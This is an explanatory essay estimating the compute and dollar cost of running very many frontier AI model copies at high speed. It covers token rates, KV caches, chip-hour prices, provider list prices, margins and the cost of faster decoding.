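# The compute cost of running very large numbers of frontier AI copies at many times human speed

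## What is a copy, and how fast is human speed?

Some forecasts of advanced AI assume that a company or state could run a very large number of copies of its best model at once, each working far faster than a person. Whether anyone could afford this depends on how much text the copies write in total and what that text costs to produce.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the assumption in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Under his definition, the resources that trained the model could also run "millions of instances of it", which he said matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027. The model could take in information and act at "roughly 10–100x human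 speed", though it may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it works with. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and asked readers to picture 50 million such geniuses, which Fortune (2026) rendered as 50 million Nobel Prize winners. His figures for speed vary within a few paragraphs: 10 to 100 times human speed in the definition, then "hundreds of times faster than humans", then ten actions for every human one. Perhaps the last figure allows for waiting, but he doesn't say so. None of these multiples can be used in a budget until someone defines "copy" and "human speed".

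### How a model runs

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same while the model runs. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, which then process text in two stages.

Prefill is the reading stage, in which the chips process the input, such as instructions and documents. Because all of this text already exists, they can process thousands of tokens at the same time. For each token, they compute intermediate results called keys and values, and keep them in memory because later tokens depend on them. These stored results make up the KV cache.

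Decode is the writing stage, and it goes one token at a time. The model produces a token, adds it to the text and starts on the next. No step can begin before the previous one has ended, since each new token depends on all the tokens before it. At every step the chips must also move the weights they need, and the whole KV cache, from memory to their processors. The arithmetic for a single token is small next to that traffic, so a chip that serves only one stream of text spends most of its time waiting for memory. This is why Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, rates chips for this kind of work by the speed of their memory. (His forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025.)

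A copy here is one running stream of such work. Each copy has its own context, which is everything it has read and written so far, and its own KV cache, which records that context, but it shares its weights with other copies. At each decode step, the chips can fetch the weights once and use them to produce the next token for a whole batch of copies, so 200,000 copies need fewer than 200,000 sets of chips. Throughput is the total number of output tokens per second that a set of chips produces for all its copies. A bigger batch raises throughput, up to a point, because each fetch of the weights serves more copies.

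Dean gives an example that shows how much sharing the weights saves. He assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) at half a byte each, so the weights fill 5 terabytes. He puts them on a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, reserves 1.8 terabytes for other uses, and leaves the remaining 11 terabytes for KV caches. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, each copy needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so the chip has room for 440 copies. Every decode step then moves 16 terabytes. The chip's memory can deliver 720 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second. A thousand of these chips, each holding one set of weights, run 440,000 copies and generate about 20 million tokens a second in total. If every copy needed its own weights, the 440 copies on one chip would take up more than 2,200 terabytes instead of 16.

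The chip in this case is hypothetical. Dean equates it with 100 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, in processing power, and with 200 of them in memory speed. By processing power, his 440 copies per chip work out to about four per H100. The 25 gigabytes per copy is also low. For a model with the number of layers and the width that he assumes, an uncompressed KV cache of 20,000 tokens would be about ten times as large. Developers do compress these caches, but the number of copies that fit depends directly on how much they can compress them.

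### How fast is a person?

A model's speed in tokens per second is easy to measure, but a comparable human figure is much harder to determine because people don't think in tokens and much of their thinking never becomes words.

In a 2023 forecast, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt put human thinking speed at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second at 1.33 tokens a word. He took the figure from Korba's study of inner speech, partly because it is close to other measures. People read about 300 words a minute and can follow speech at about 400, though they speak at only about 160. Korba's study also gives a much higher figure. People seem to think in condensed fragments, and expanding these into complete sentences raises the rate to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. Models mostly write complete sentences, so there is a case for using the higher figure, by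 which today's models would be slow.

Other writers measure human speed differently. The charts in *AI 2027* put human thinking at 10 words a second, about 13 tokens. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference*, starts from a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a little under 6 tokens a second. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second. He calls this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and points readers to their own internal monologue.

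From here on, human speed means 10 output tokens a second (450 words a minute), a round number between Steinhardt's figure and the one in *AI 2027*. A copy's speed multiple is its output in tokens a second divided by 10, so the copies in Dean's case, which produce 45 tokens a second, run at 4.5 times human speed.

Amodei's "10–100x" is a much smaller multiple on this scale. He explained in a footnote to the 2024 essay that the figure was roughly the speed of AI systems at the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If a page has 400 words, writing it in 20 seconds takes about 27 tokens a second, less than three times human speed as defined here. Amodei gets a larger multiple because he compares the model with a person *writing* a page, and his range implies that the person needs between three minutes and half an hour. That comparison is reasonable,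 but someone who multiplied his upper figure of 100 by 10 tokens a second would be planning for copies that write 1,000 tokens a second, nearly forty times the speed he was describing.

### Why it is only a convention

Counting the words in a person's inner speech leaves out some of their thinking, because people can recognise a face or see that a proof has gone wrong well before putting anything into words.

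Tokens are an imperfect measure on the machine's side too. *AI 2027* points out that a token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal results a model computes to produce it consist of thousands of numbers. In its scenario, a developer has by 2027 trained a model to pass these internal results forward directly, without writing its reasoning out as text. Counting tokens per second would miss much of that model's thinking.

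Steinhardt also noted that comparing word rates can understate a model's speed, because models often write finished products, such as working code or an argument with references, which a person would take far longer to compose than to think the same number of words. The comparison can also overstate a model's speed, because models use more words to say the same thing.

A model that generates tokens quickly does not necessarily finish tasks quickly. Ng notes that an agent (a model that plans, uses tools and revises its own drafts) might easily generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows a user anything. At 50 times human speed, generating 300,000 tokens takes ten minutes. The total time also includes any waiting, such as for a program to run or an experiment to end, which faster token generation does not shorten.

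The *AI 2027* scenario makes large deductions of this kind. In its account of March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. The scenario counts them as only 50,000 excellent programmers working at that speed, because it takes several copies to match one programmer's output. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate roughly eight copies per programmer, which would make 25,000, so the two figures don't quite match. This workforce speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by a factor of four. *AI 2027* attributes the modest gain to bottlenecks elsewhere and diminishing returns from extra programming.

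### The standard example

All the cost calculations assume 200,000 copies running all year at 50 times human speed. The scale comes from *AI 2027*, where a chart marks two points for the company's research models, 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed and 300,000 at 50 times.

- One copy writes 50 × 10 = 500 tokens a second. It would finish Amodei's page in about one second.
- All the copies together write 200,000 × 500 = 100 million tokens a second.
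- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the year's output is about 3.2 quadrillion tokens (3.2 followed by 15 zeros, give or take the decimal point), or some 2.4 quadrillion words.

If human speed is 13.3 tokens a second, as in the scenario, the two points on the chart equal 80 million and 200 million tokens a second. The standard example falls between them.

The total depends directly on which measure of human speed is used. The table shows what "200,000 copies at 50 times human speed" would mean under each measure, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

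| Measure of human speed | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Total for 200,000 copies at 50 times that speed (tokens a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking, in Situational Awareness | 75 | 1.7 | 17 million |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 36 million |
| Reading, in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference* | 250 | 5.6 | 56 million |
| Thinking, Steinhardt's figure | 380 | 8.4 | 84 million |
| Convention adopted here | 450 | 10 | 100 million |
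| Thinking, in *AI 2027* | 600 | 13.3 | 133 million |
| Inner speech expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 930 million |

The totals differ by a factor of eight even without the last row, which no forecaster has adopted. Two people could therefore agree on the number of copies, the speed multiple and the price of a token, and still get costs that differ by that much.

The example overstates the copies' output because it is based on every copy writing without pause for the whole year, whereas working agents spend part of their time waiting. It also counts only output tokens. Copies that do research or write software also have to read, often a great deal, and the prefill for that reading comes on top of generating the 100 million tokens a second.

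Very different combinations of copies and speed can produce the same total. A million copies at 10 times human speed also generate 100 million tokens a second, so the standard example is at or below the bottom of Amodei's range, if we read his multiples on this scale. Fifty million copies at that speed would generate fifty times as much.

Ten million copies at human speed also write 100 million tokens a second. They could cover ten million separate jobs, which suits work that divides easily, but they can't speed up a single line of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. If such a chain takes a year at human speed, a copy at 50 times human speed finishes it in about a week. Tokens from faster copies generally cost more, because each copy has to share its chips with fewer others.

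## What does a token cost?

The serving cost of a token is the chip-time a model uses to read or write it, multiplied by the market price of chip-time. This is what the provider spends on chips, power and buildings. The public pays a list price several times higher. A company that runs its own model pays the serving cost, while a government that buys tokens from that company pays something closer to the list price.

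No developer of closed frontier models publishes its serving costs, or the model sizes needed to estimate them. The research institute Epoch AI says in *Is a compute crunch coming* that it knows little about how these models are built. Any calculation therefore has to start from a guess. For Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models in mid-2026, a plausible guess is 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, of which each token uses 1.3 trillion. This is based on research into the best model size for a given amount of training compute, and on another guess, that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s to train the model in late 2025.

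### Chip-time for input

During prefill, the chips multiply the numbers that represent each input token by the model's weights. Large models now split most of their weights into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The weights that a token passes through are its active parameters. Each active parameter requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so with 1.3 trillion active parameters, a million input tokens take 2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million operations, or 2.6 × 10¹⁸.

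Because prefill handles thousands of tokens at once, the chips have plenty of arithmetic to do for every weight they fetch, and their arithmetic speed sets the pace. Nvidia's GB300 chip can do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at one byte per number. Software never keeps a chip fully busy, so assume that it reaches 60% of this. A million input tokens then take about 870 seconds on one chip, or 0.24 chip-hours. (This leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which adds up in very long contexts.)

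### Chip-time for output

Output needs a different calculation because decode spends most of its time moving data. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips that work as a single machine. According to Epoch AI, each rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chips can read that memory) of 576 terabytes a second, or 8 terabytes a second per chip.

The model's weights fill 10 terabytes, about half of the memory, and KV caches can use the rest. The chips have to read all the weights at every step, even though one token needs only 13% of them, because the copies in a batch are writing different tokens and together use nearly all the experts. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast does the same accounting for DeepSeek V3, an open model with about 37 billion active parameters out of 700 billion. There too, the chips have to fetch all 700 billion at each step,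 plus a separate KV cache for every copy.

For the guessed model, the steps are:

- Each token of context takes up 230 kilobytes of KV cache, and the average copy has 500,000 tokens of context. Its cache is therefore 115 gigabytes, and 87 copies fit in the rack.
- Every decode step reads about 20 terabytes. Divided among 87 copies, that is 230 gigabytes each, half of it the copy's own cache and half its share of the weights.
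- The model guesses a few tokens ahead and checks the guesses in the same step, a technique known as multi-token prediction. Assume that this yields three tokens a step. A million tokens then take 333,000 steps, in which the chips read about 77 million gigabytes.
- At 70% of its rated bandwidth, one chip reads 5.6 terabytes a second. It would need 13,700 seconds, or 3.8 chip-hours.

An output token therefore takes about 16 times as much chip-time as an input token. Little of that time goes to arithmetic, since multiplying by the weights takes the rack about 3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond step.

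At three tokens every 50 milliseconds, each copy writes 60 tokens a second, which is six times human speed, and the rack produces about 5,200 tokens a second in total. The figure of 3.8 chip-hours therefore applies to copies much slower than those in the standard example, which write 500 tokens a second each and would need more chip-hours per token.

### From chip-hours to dollars

At the end of 2025, a company could rent a gigawatt of GB300 capacity, about 450,000 chips, on a multi-year contract for roughly $13 billion a year, or $3.30 per chip-hour. At this rate, the guessed model costs $0.79 per million input tokens and about $12.50 per million output tokens.

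However, the price of chip time depends on how a company gets it. By mid-2026 a three-year rental cost about $3.96 an hour, while a large operator that owned its chips paid perhaps $2.65. Companies that need chips at short notice pay even more. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

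The technical assumptions matter much more than the rent. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change in assumptions | Cost of a million output tokens |
| --- | --- |
| None | $12.50 |
| Chip-hour at $3.96 | $15.00 |
| Chip-hour at $2.65 | $10.10 |
| Two tokens per step, not three | $18.80 |
| Average context of 100,000 tokens, not 500,000 | $2.50 |
| KV cache of 23 kilobytes per token, not 230 | $1.25 |

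The figure of three tokens per step may be too high. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that speculative decoding, a closely related technique, gives at most about a twofold gain. The paper also includes two further delays, the time to send data between chips and the fixed time each operation takes to start. The calculation above has no separate term for either, although its allowance for imperfect efficiency may cover part of them.

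The KV cache size is the least reliable of these numbers. The 230 kilobytes come from a rule of thumb, loosely fitted to models whose designs are public, that the cache per token grows with the square root of the active parameters. Among those models, Meta's Llama 3 405B needs about 260 kilobytes a token at one byte per number, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro needs about 5. If Anthropic compressed its caches as tightly for the model's size as DeepSeek does, its cache would take 23 kilobytes a token. Alderson's *A brief history of KV cache compression developments* puts the total reduction in cache size since 2017 at roughly a hundredfold. Compressing too hard may make a model worse, which is a reason to expect the most expensive models to compress less than they could.

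An average context of 500,000 tokens is also on the long side, since it is half the maximum Anthropic allows. With shorter contexts, more copies can share each read of the weights, and each copy has less cache to read. *Token economics* (jianyuh, 2026) gives an example in which a rack produces about 128,000 tokens a second, nearly 25 times the throughput above. Nearly all of the difference comes from the batch size, which is about 2,000 in that example and 87 here. If that rack also had 72 chips at $3.30 an hour each, a million output tokens would cost about 50 cents.

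The $12.50 figure is for a very large model with very long contexts, so the true serving cost could easily be several times lower. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes full racks around the clock, and a provider whose customers mostly work in the daytime has to pay for idle chips at night. Copies that run day and night all year would not leave chips idle in this way.

### List prices

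Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5. On the estimates above, Anthropic kept 92% of the input price and 75% of the output price after paying for the chips. It kept a smaller share of the output price because an output token takes 16 times as much chip-time as an input token, but Anthropic charges only five times as much for it.

Prices have fallen since. The newest versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and each costs $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is cheaper, at $2 and $10 until the end of November and $4 and $20 after that. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. A buyer can't tell from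 the price whether a cheaper model is smaller, more efficient or sold at a thinner margin.

Providers also charge more for faster answers. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic halves the price of Fable 5.2 for work that can wait and doubles it for a faster mode.

### What an agent's bill contains

Most of the tokens that an agent's owner pays for are input, so multiplying the output price by the number of tokens a copy writes leaves most of them out. An agent calls the model many times in a row. It writes a command, a program runs the command and returns a result, and the agent reads the result before writing again. Each call includes the entire context so far, and the provider bills all of it as input. If an agent has 50,000 tokens in its context and writes 1,000 tokens per call, its owner pays for 50 input tokens with each output token, so 98% of the billed tokens are input.

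In logs from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, input made up 98.8% of the tokens for Claude Fable 5 on a typical day, and between 98.0% and 98.9% for three other leading models.

Most of this input is text that the model has already read. If the agent in the example has received 4,000 tokens of new results since its last call, the other 46,000 are the same as before. The provider can keep the KV cache for those tokens and skip the prefill, and it charges much less for them. For Mythos 5, the discount was 90%, which made the price $1 per million cached tokens. Anthropic cut this to $0.25 with Fable 5.1 (TechSpot, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*). With Fable 5.2, it now charges $0.20, or 2.5% of the normal input price. Probably 80% to 95% of input is cached, but this too is an estimate.

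These figures are enough to calculate the total cost per million output tokens, including the input that goes with them. If 98% of tokens are input, each million output tokens comes with 49 million input tokens. With 80% of the input cached, 9.8 million tokens are new and 39.2 million are cached. With 95% cached, only 2.45 million are new.

This estimate of serving cost counts cached tokens as free, because the chips have already computed their keys and values and the output figure includes the cost of reading the cache at each step. It leaves out the cost of storing caches while agents wait for their tools. The new input adds between $2 and $8 to the $12.50 for output, for a total of about $14 to $20.

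At Mythos 5's list prices, the higher case costs $187 (9.8 × $10 for new input, 39.2 × $1 for cached input and $50 for output), and the lower case costs $121. The table shows the same calculation for newer models. The prices of Gemini 4 Neon, a faster and cheaper relative of Carbon, come from Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*.

| Dollars per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | All-in, per million output tokens |
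| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving cost of the guessed model | 0.79 | 0 (assumed) | 12.50 | 14–20 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 50 | 121–187 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 50 | 86–158 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 8 | 0.20 | 40 | 69–126 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 20 | 39–67 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 0.15 | 15 | 29–50 |

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the price of output fell by 20% and the all-in price by a third or more, mostly because cached input became much cheaper. The table slightly understates Anthropic's prices because it leaves out the extra charge for putting text into the cache. For Fable 5.2, Franzen lists $10 per million tokens for input cached for five minutes, against $8 for uncached input. That adds between $5 and $20 to the all-in figure.

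The all-in cost also depends on the share of tokens that are input. OpenRouter logged a 98.8% share for Fable 5, which means 82 input tokens for each output token instead of 49. At that ratio, the all-in cost rises to $16–26 at serving cost and $170–280 at Mythos 5's list prices. A copy that mostly thinks and rarely uses a tool needs far less input, so its all-in cost could approach the price of output alone. Nobody knows which pattern 200,000 copies doing research would follow, because OpenRouter's ratio reflects how today's agents use their tools, and its customers are mostly paying for other work.

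### Do the margins fit?

The all-in figures imply that Mythos 5 has a gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) of 88 to 89%. The same method gives 83 to 84% for Claude Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper Anthropic model. That estimate relies on a guess that Opus 4.8 has 3 trillion parameters, 650 billion of them active, and runs on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. If only 400 billion are active, its margin would be 87 to 89%.

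SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, has published similar margins, which are also outside estimates. In April 2026 it estimated Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at over 70%. In June it estimated the margin on API sales of Opus 4.8 at over 80%, and in July it raised its estimate for all API sales to over 85%.

Anthropic's prospectus offers a better check because it contains the company's own accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85% of revenue, or 66% after partner fees and marketing. The $2.38 billion excludes free Claude users, who cost up to $640 million more by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Including the full $640 million would lower the 85% to about 81%.

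This agrees well with the estimates, but it can't confirm the guess about the size of Mythos 5. The accounts combine results for all the models Anthropic sells, and for both subscriptions and per-token sales. A smaller model running on more expensive or partly idle chips would produce the same margin.

The accounts allow a rough estimate without guessing the model's size. If serving takes 15% of revenue and Mythos 5 is typical, its all-in serving cost is 15% of $121 to $187, or about $18 to $28 per million output tokens. The true figure is probably lower, since many customers pay less than the list price. The estimate is still some evidence against the cheapest cases, such as a tightly compressed KV cache with every chip busy, which would leave Anthropic with a margin of around 95% on this model.

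Margins may not stay this high. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, and said that its September price cuts came with gains in efficiency and preserved its margins. If the guessed serving cost for Mythos 5 also applies to Mythos 5.2, the margin on Mythos 5.2 at the new prices would be 79 to 84%.

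Gross margin also leaves out the cost of creating the model. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep paying for new ones to keep its customers. If half of its research and development counted as a cost of revenue, the gross margin for the first half of the year would have been about 55%. OnlyCFO chose half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is. Buyers who pay list price help fund this research, but a developer deciding whether to run more copies of a model it has already trained can ignore the cost of training.

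Anthropic told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded its available compute. While that lasts, a developer that runs its own copies gives up the revenue it could have earned by using the same racks to serve customers. The copies cost $14 to $20 per million output tokens in cash, but the lost sales could be worth several times as much.

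## Why does a faster copy cost more?

An operator can speed up a copy from 60 tokens a second (the speed used in the $12.50 estimate) to 500 (the speed in the standard example) by letting fewer copies share the chips, generating more tokens in each decode step, spreading the model over more chips, or buying a different kind of chip.

### Sharing one read of the weights

Steinhardt's 2022 essay *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* gives a small example of where sharing the weights stops reducing the cost per token. The model is 16 square matrices with 4,096 rows each, about half a gigabyte of weights, running on one Nvidia A100 chip. To produce a token for a single copy, the chip spends 330 microseconds reading weights and 1.6 microseconds on arithmetic. With 256 copies in the batch, reading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400. Each token takes only slightly longer, but the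 chip now produces 256 at once, so the cost per token falls about 200-fold.

Beyond that size, a bigger batch slows every copy without making tokens cheaper, because the arithmetic for 512 copies takes twice as long as for 256. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn puts the threshold at about 295 tokens per step for a newer setup, regardless of model size. This figure applies to models that use all their weights for every token. A model split into experts has a higher threshold, because each token uses only a few of the experts that the chips have read.

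Measured savings are smaller than in Steinhardt's example. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Zhuang et al., 2026) reports that raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 on Nvidia's A800 chips cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of 6 if sharing were perfect.

### A rack serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI worked through the same trade-off for current hardware in May 2026, as part of its estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It used Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack has the same memory bandwidth as the GB300 rack, 576 terabytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take 500 gigabytes. Each copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, so its context averages about 8,500 tokens and its KV cache about 0.28 gigabytes.

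With B copies in the batch, every decode step reads the weights once and each copy's cache once:

time to read memory = (500 + 0.28 × B) gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes a second ≈ 0.87 + 0.0005 × B milliseconds

For a batch of B copies, the arithmetic takes about 0.0015 × B milliseconds per step. Two thirds of this is prefill for other requests, which the chips can do while decode keeps the memory busy, a technique called chunked prefill. A step lasts as long as the slower of the arithmetic and the memory reads, which take equal time at a batch of about 870. Each extra copy raises the rack's throughput until the batch reaches that size, after which throughput stays flat and the copies get slower. With contexts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover comes at only 130 copies, because the arithmetic grows faster than the reading.

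According to this formula, a rack with a small batch could take more than 1,100 steps a second. Real systems are much slower. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design, the model overestimated performance by a factor of five on average. The model fitted the results much better once Epoch assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and that every step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The delay covers things like sending messages between chips and scheduling work.

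With these corrections, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds and the whole step takes at least 7.9 milliseconds, so the maximum is about 127 steps a second. The table shows results for different batch sizes with the same corrections, assuming one token per step. These figures are calculated from Epoch's values, not measured.

| Copies in the batch | Milliseconds per step | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, whole rack | Cost per token (10,000 copies = 1) |
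| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 28.1 | 36 | 356,000 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 12.7 | 79 | 236,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 11.1 | 90 | 180,000 | 2 |
| 870 | 9.3 | 108 | 94,000 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 124 | 12,000 | 29 |

Speed is cheap at first. Going from 36 to 79 tokens a second more than doubles a copy's speed and adds only half to the cost. Near the limit it becomes extremely expensive, because removing copies from the batch doesn't shorten the 5-millisecond delay or the time to read the weights. Going from 108 to 124 tokens a second makes each token more than seven times as expensive. (*AI 2027* charts this kind of trade-off for its fictional company.)

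The limit of 127 steps a second can vary somewhat. A rack serving a single copy could get close to 200 by skipping the experts that the copy doesn't use. But at $3.30 per chip-hour, its tokens would cost more than $300 per million, because one copy would take up the whole rack. The 5-millisecond delay is also an average over many configurations, most of them probably not tuned for speed, and Epoch expects the true delay to vary with the model and the chips.

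### Getting more tokens out of a step

At 127 steps a second, a copy has to produce about four tokens per step to write 500 tokens a second. Speculative decoding makes this possible. A separate, much smaller "draft" model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, as in prefill. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first one that differs from what it would have written, then adds one token of its own. This works like the multi-token prediction assumed for Mythos 5, except that the guesses come from a separate model.

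Guessing more tokens ahead brings diminishing returns, because one wrong token makes all the later ones useless. If the main model accepts each guessed token with probability p, then n guesses yield 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ tokens per step on average. If p is 80%, four guesses yield 3.4 tokens, exceeding four tokens takes seven guesses, and no number of guesses yields more than five.

Epoch AI says the best current methods speed up decoding threefold, up from twofold in its 2025 paper. At three tokens per step, a copy of Kimi K2.6 would generate about 380 tokens a second, or 38 times human speed.

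At four tokens per step, each copy would just reach 500 tokens a second, but only with about 100 copies on the rack. Together they would produce 50,000 tokens a second, a seventh of the rack's output at the cheapest setting in the table. At five tokens per step, each step could last 10 milliseconds, so the rack could run three or four hundred copies at only about twice the cheapest cost per token. The cost of a very fast copy depends heavily on how accurately the draft model predicts tokens. Its predictions are most accurate on predictable text, and research text may not be very predictable.

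### Spreading the model over more chips

The rack in Epoch's example has a fixed number of chips. More chips would shorten each step, since each chip would have less to read and compute. Steinhardt's essay describes cutting every matrix into square blocks and giving each chip one block. In his small example, four chips finish each layer in 6 microseconds instead of 25. This speed-up adds no cost, because four chips for a quarter of the time cost the same as one chip for the full time.

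Splitting a model across more chips adds nothing to the cost per token until the blocks become too small to keep a chip busy. Steinhardt puts that point at roughly 500 to 2,000 A100s for large models of the time. Beyond it, an operator has to waste some capacity, and Steinhardt's rule is that k² times the speed costs k times as much per token. For example, an operator who halves both the side of each block and the number of copies in the batch (k = 2) gets four times the speed at twice the cost per token.

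- The model now covers four times as many chips.
- Each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic to do but runs at half its former efficiency, so a step takes a quarter of the time.
- Four times the chips for a quarter of the time cost the same per step, but the step serves half as many copies. Each token therefore costs twice as much.

The rule assumes that chips can run every important operation efficiently in large batches, and that the limit is always arithmetic, memory bandwidth or the network bandwidth of a single machine. It also leaves out latency, the fixed time that every exchange between chips takes however little data they send. Steinhardt put this at one or two microseconds per exchange and warned that it would eventually stop the speed-up. Even allowing for latency, he estimated that a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla could complete a step every 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400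 steps a second.

Latency turned out to be a much bigger obstacle. Ege Erdil's 2025 Epoch AI paper on inference gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for one common type of exchange among the eight H100s in a single machine. If each of Chinchilla's 160 consecutive matrix multiplications ended with one of these exchanges, the exchanges alone would take 4.8 milliseconds, seven times as long as Steinhardt's entire step. Erdil concludes that latency is the main reason providers don't serve models much faster.

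Erdil's own rule takes latency into account. His program searches through the ways of dividing a model among chips and finds the fastest one at each cost per token. In its results, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters and falls with the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth. A model ten times as large takes about three times as long per token. The GB300 has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, which would make a model only about a third faster. A simplified calculation that assumes unlimited network bandwidth but some latency gives the same pattern. Erdil calls the rule "far from exact". He derived it for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas most of today's largest models use only some of theirs.

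Raising the guessed version of Mythos 5 from 60 to 500 tokens a second makes it 8.3 times as fast. Under Steinhardt's rule, k is 2.9, so the cost of a million output tokens rises from $12.50 to about $36. The batch shrinks from 87 copies to 30, and those 30 are spread over about eight racks.

A direct calculation with Epoch's fixed delay gives a higher figure. At three tokens per step, a copy that writes 500 tokens a second has 6 milliseconds for each step. If the fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds, the chips have 1 millisecond left to read 20 terabytes. One rack needs 50 milliseconds to read that much, so running the same 87 copies takes 50 racks. These racks spend five sixths of their time waiting, which raises the cost sixfold to about $75. Running a thousand copies on about 300 racks would bring the increase back down to roughly threefold, because more copies would share the weights. But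 Epoch fitted its 5-millisecond delay to systems of one rack or less, and hundreds of racks may not be able to exchange results as quickly. For chips of this kind, three times the cost looks like the optimistic end of the range.

### What providers charge for speed

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell individual models at more than one speed, so their prices provide a rough check on these rules. The check is rough because prices include a margin, and providers can use high prices to ration scarce capacity.

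Anthropic introduced its fast mode in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) reported prices of $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal rate, for 2.5 times the speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, that speed would add only 58% to the cost. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the price to twice the normal rate for the same speed-up, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. The cost of providing that speed is unlikely to have fallen by two thirds between the two models, so the first price probably reflected a shortage of chips or a guess about what customers would pay.

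The price multiple has stayed at two. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists fast-mode prices of $16 and $80 for Fable 5.2, and $8 and $40 for Opus 5.5, again for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's price list also charges double for fast versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same "up to 2.5x" speed for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, once had a worse deal, with OpenAI's *Speed* listing 2 to 2.5 times the usage credits for only 1.5 times the speed.

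| Service | Speed, compared with standard | Price, compared with standard | Cost under Steinhardt's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | 2.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, fast | up to 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, fast | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, fast | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Every price is above the rule's figure, though the current ones are not far above it. The current prices are even closer to the corrected version of Epoch's model, in which going from 36 to 90 tokens a second (2.5 times the speed) doubles the cost. Some of that agreement must be luck, because Epoch's model describes Kimi K2.6 and the prices are for AI models of unknown size.

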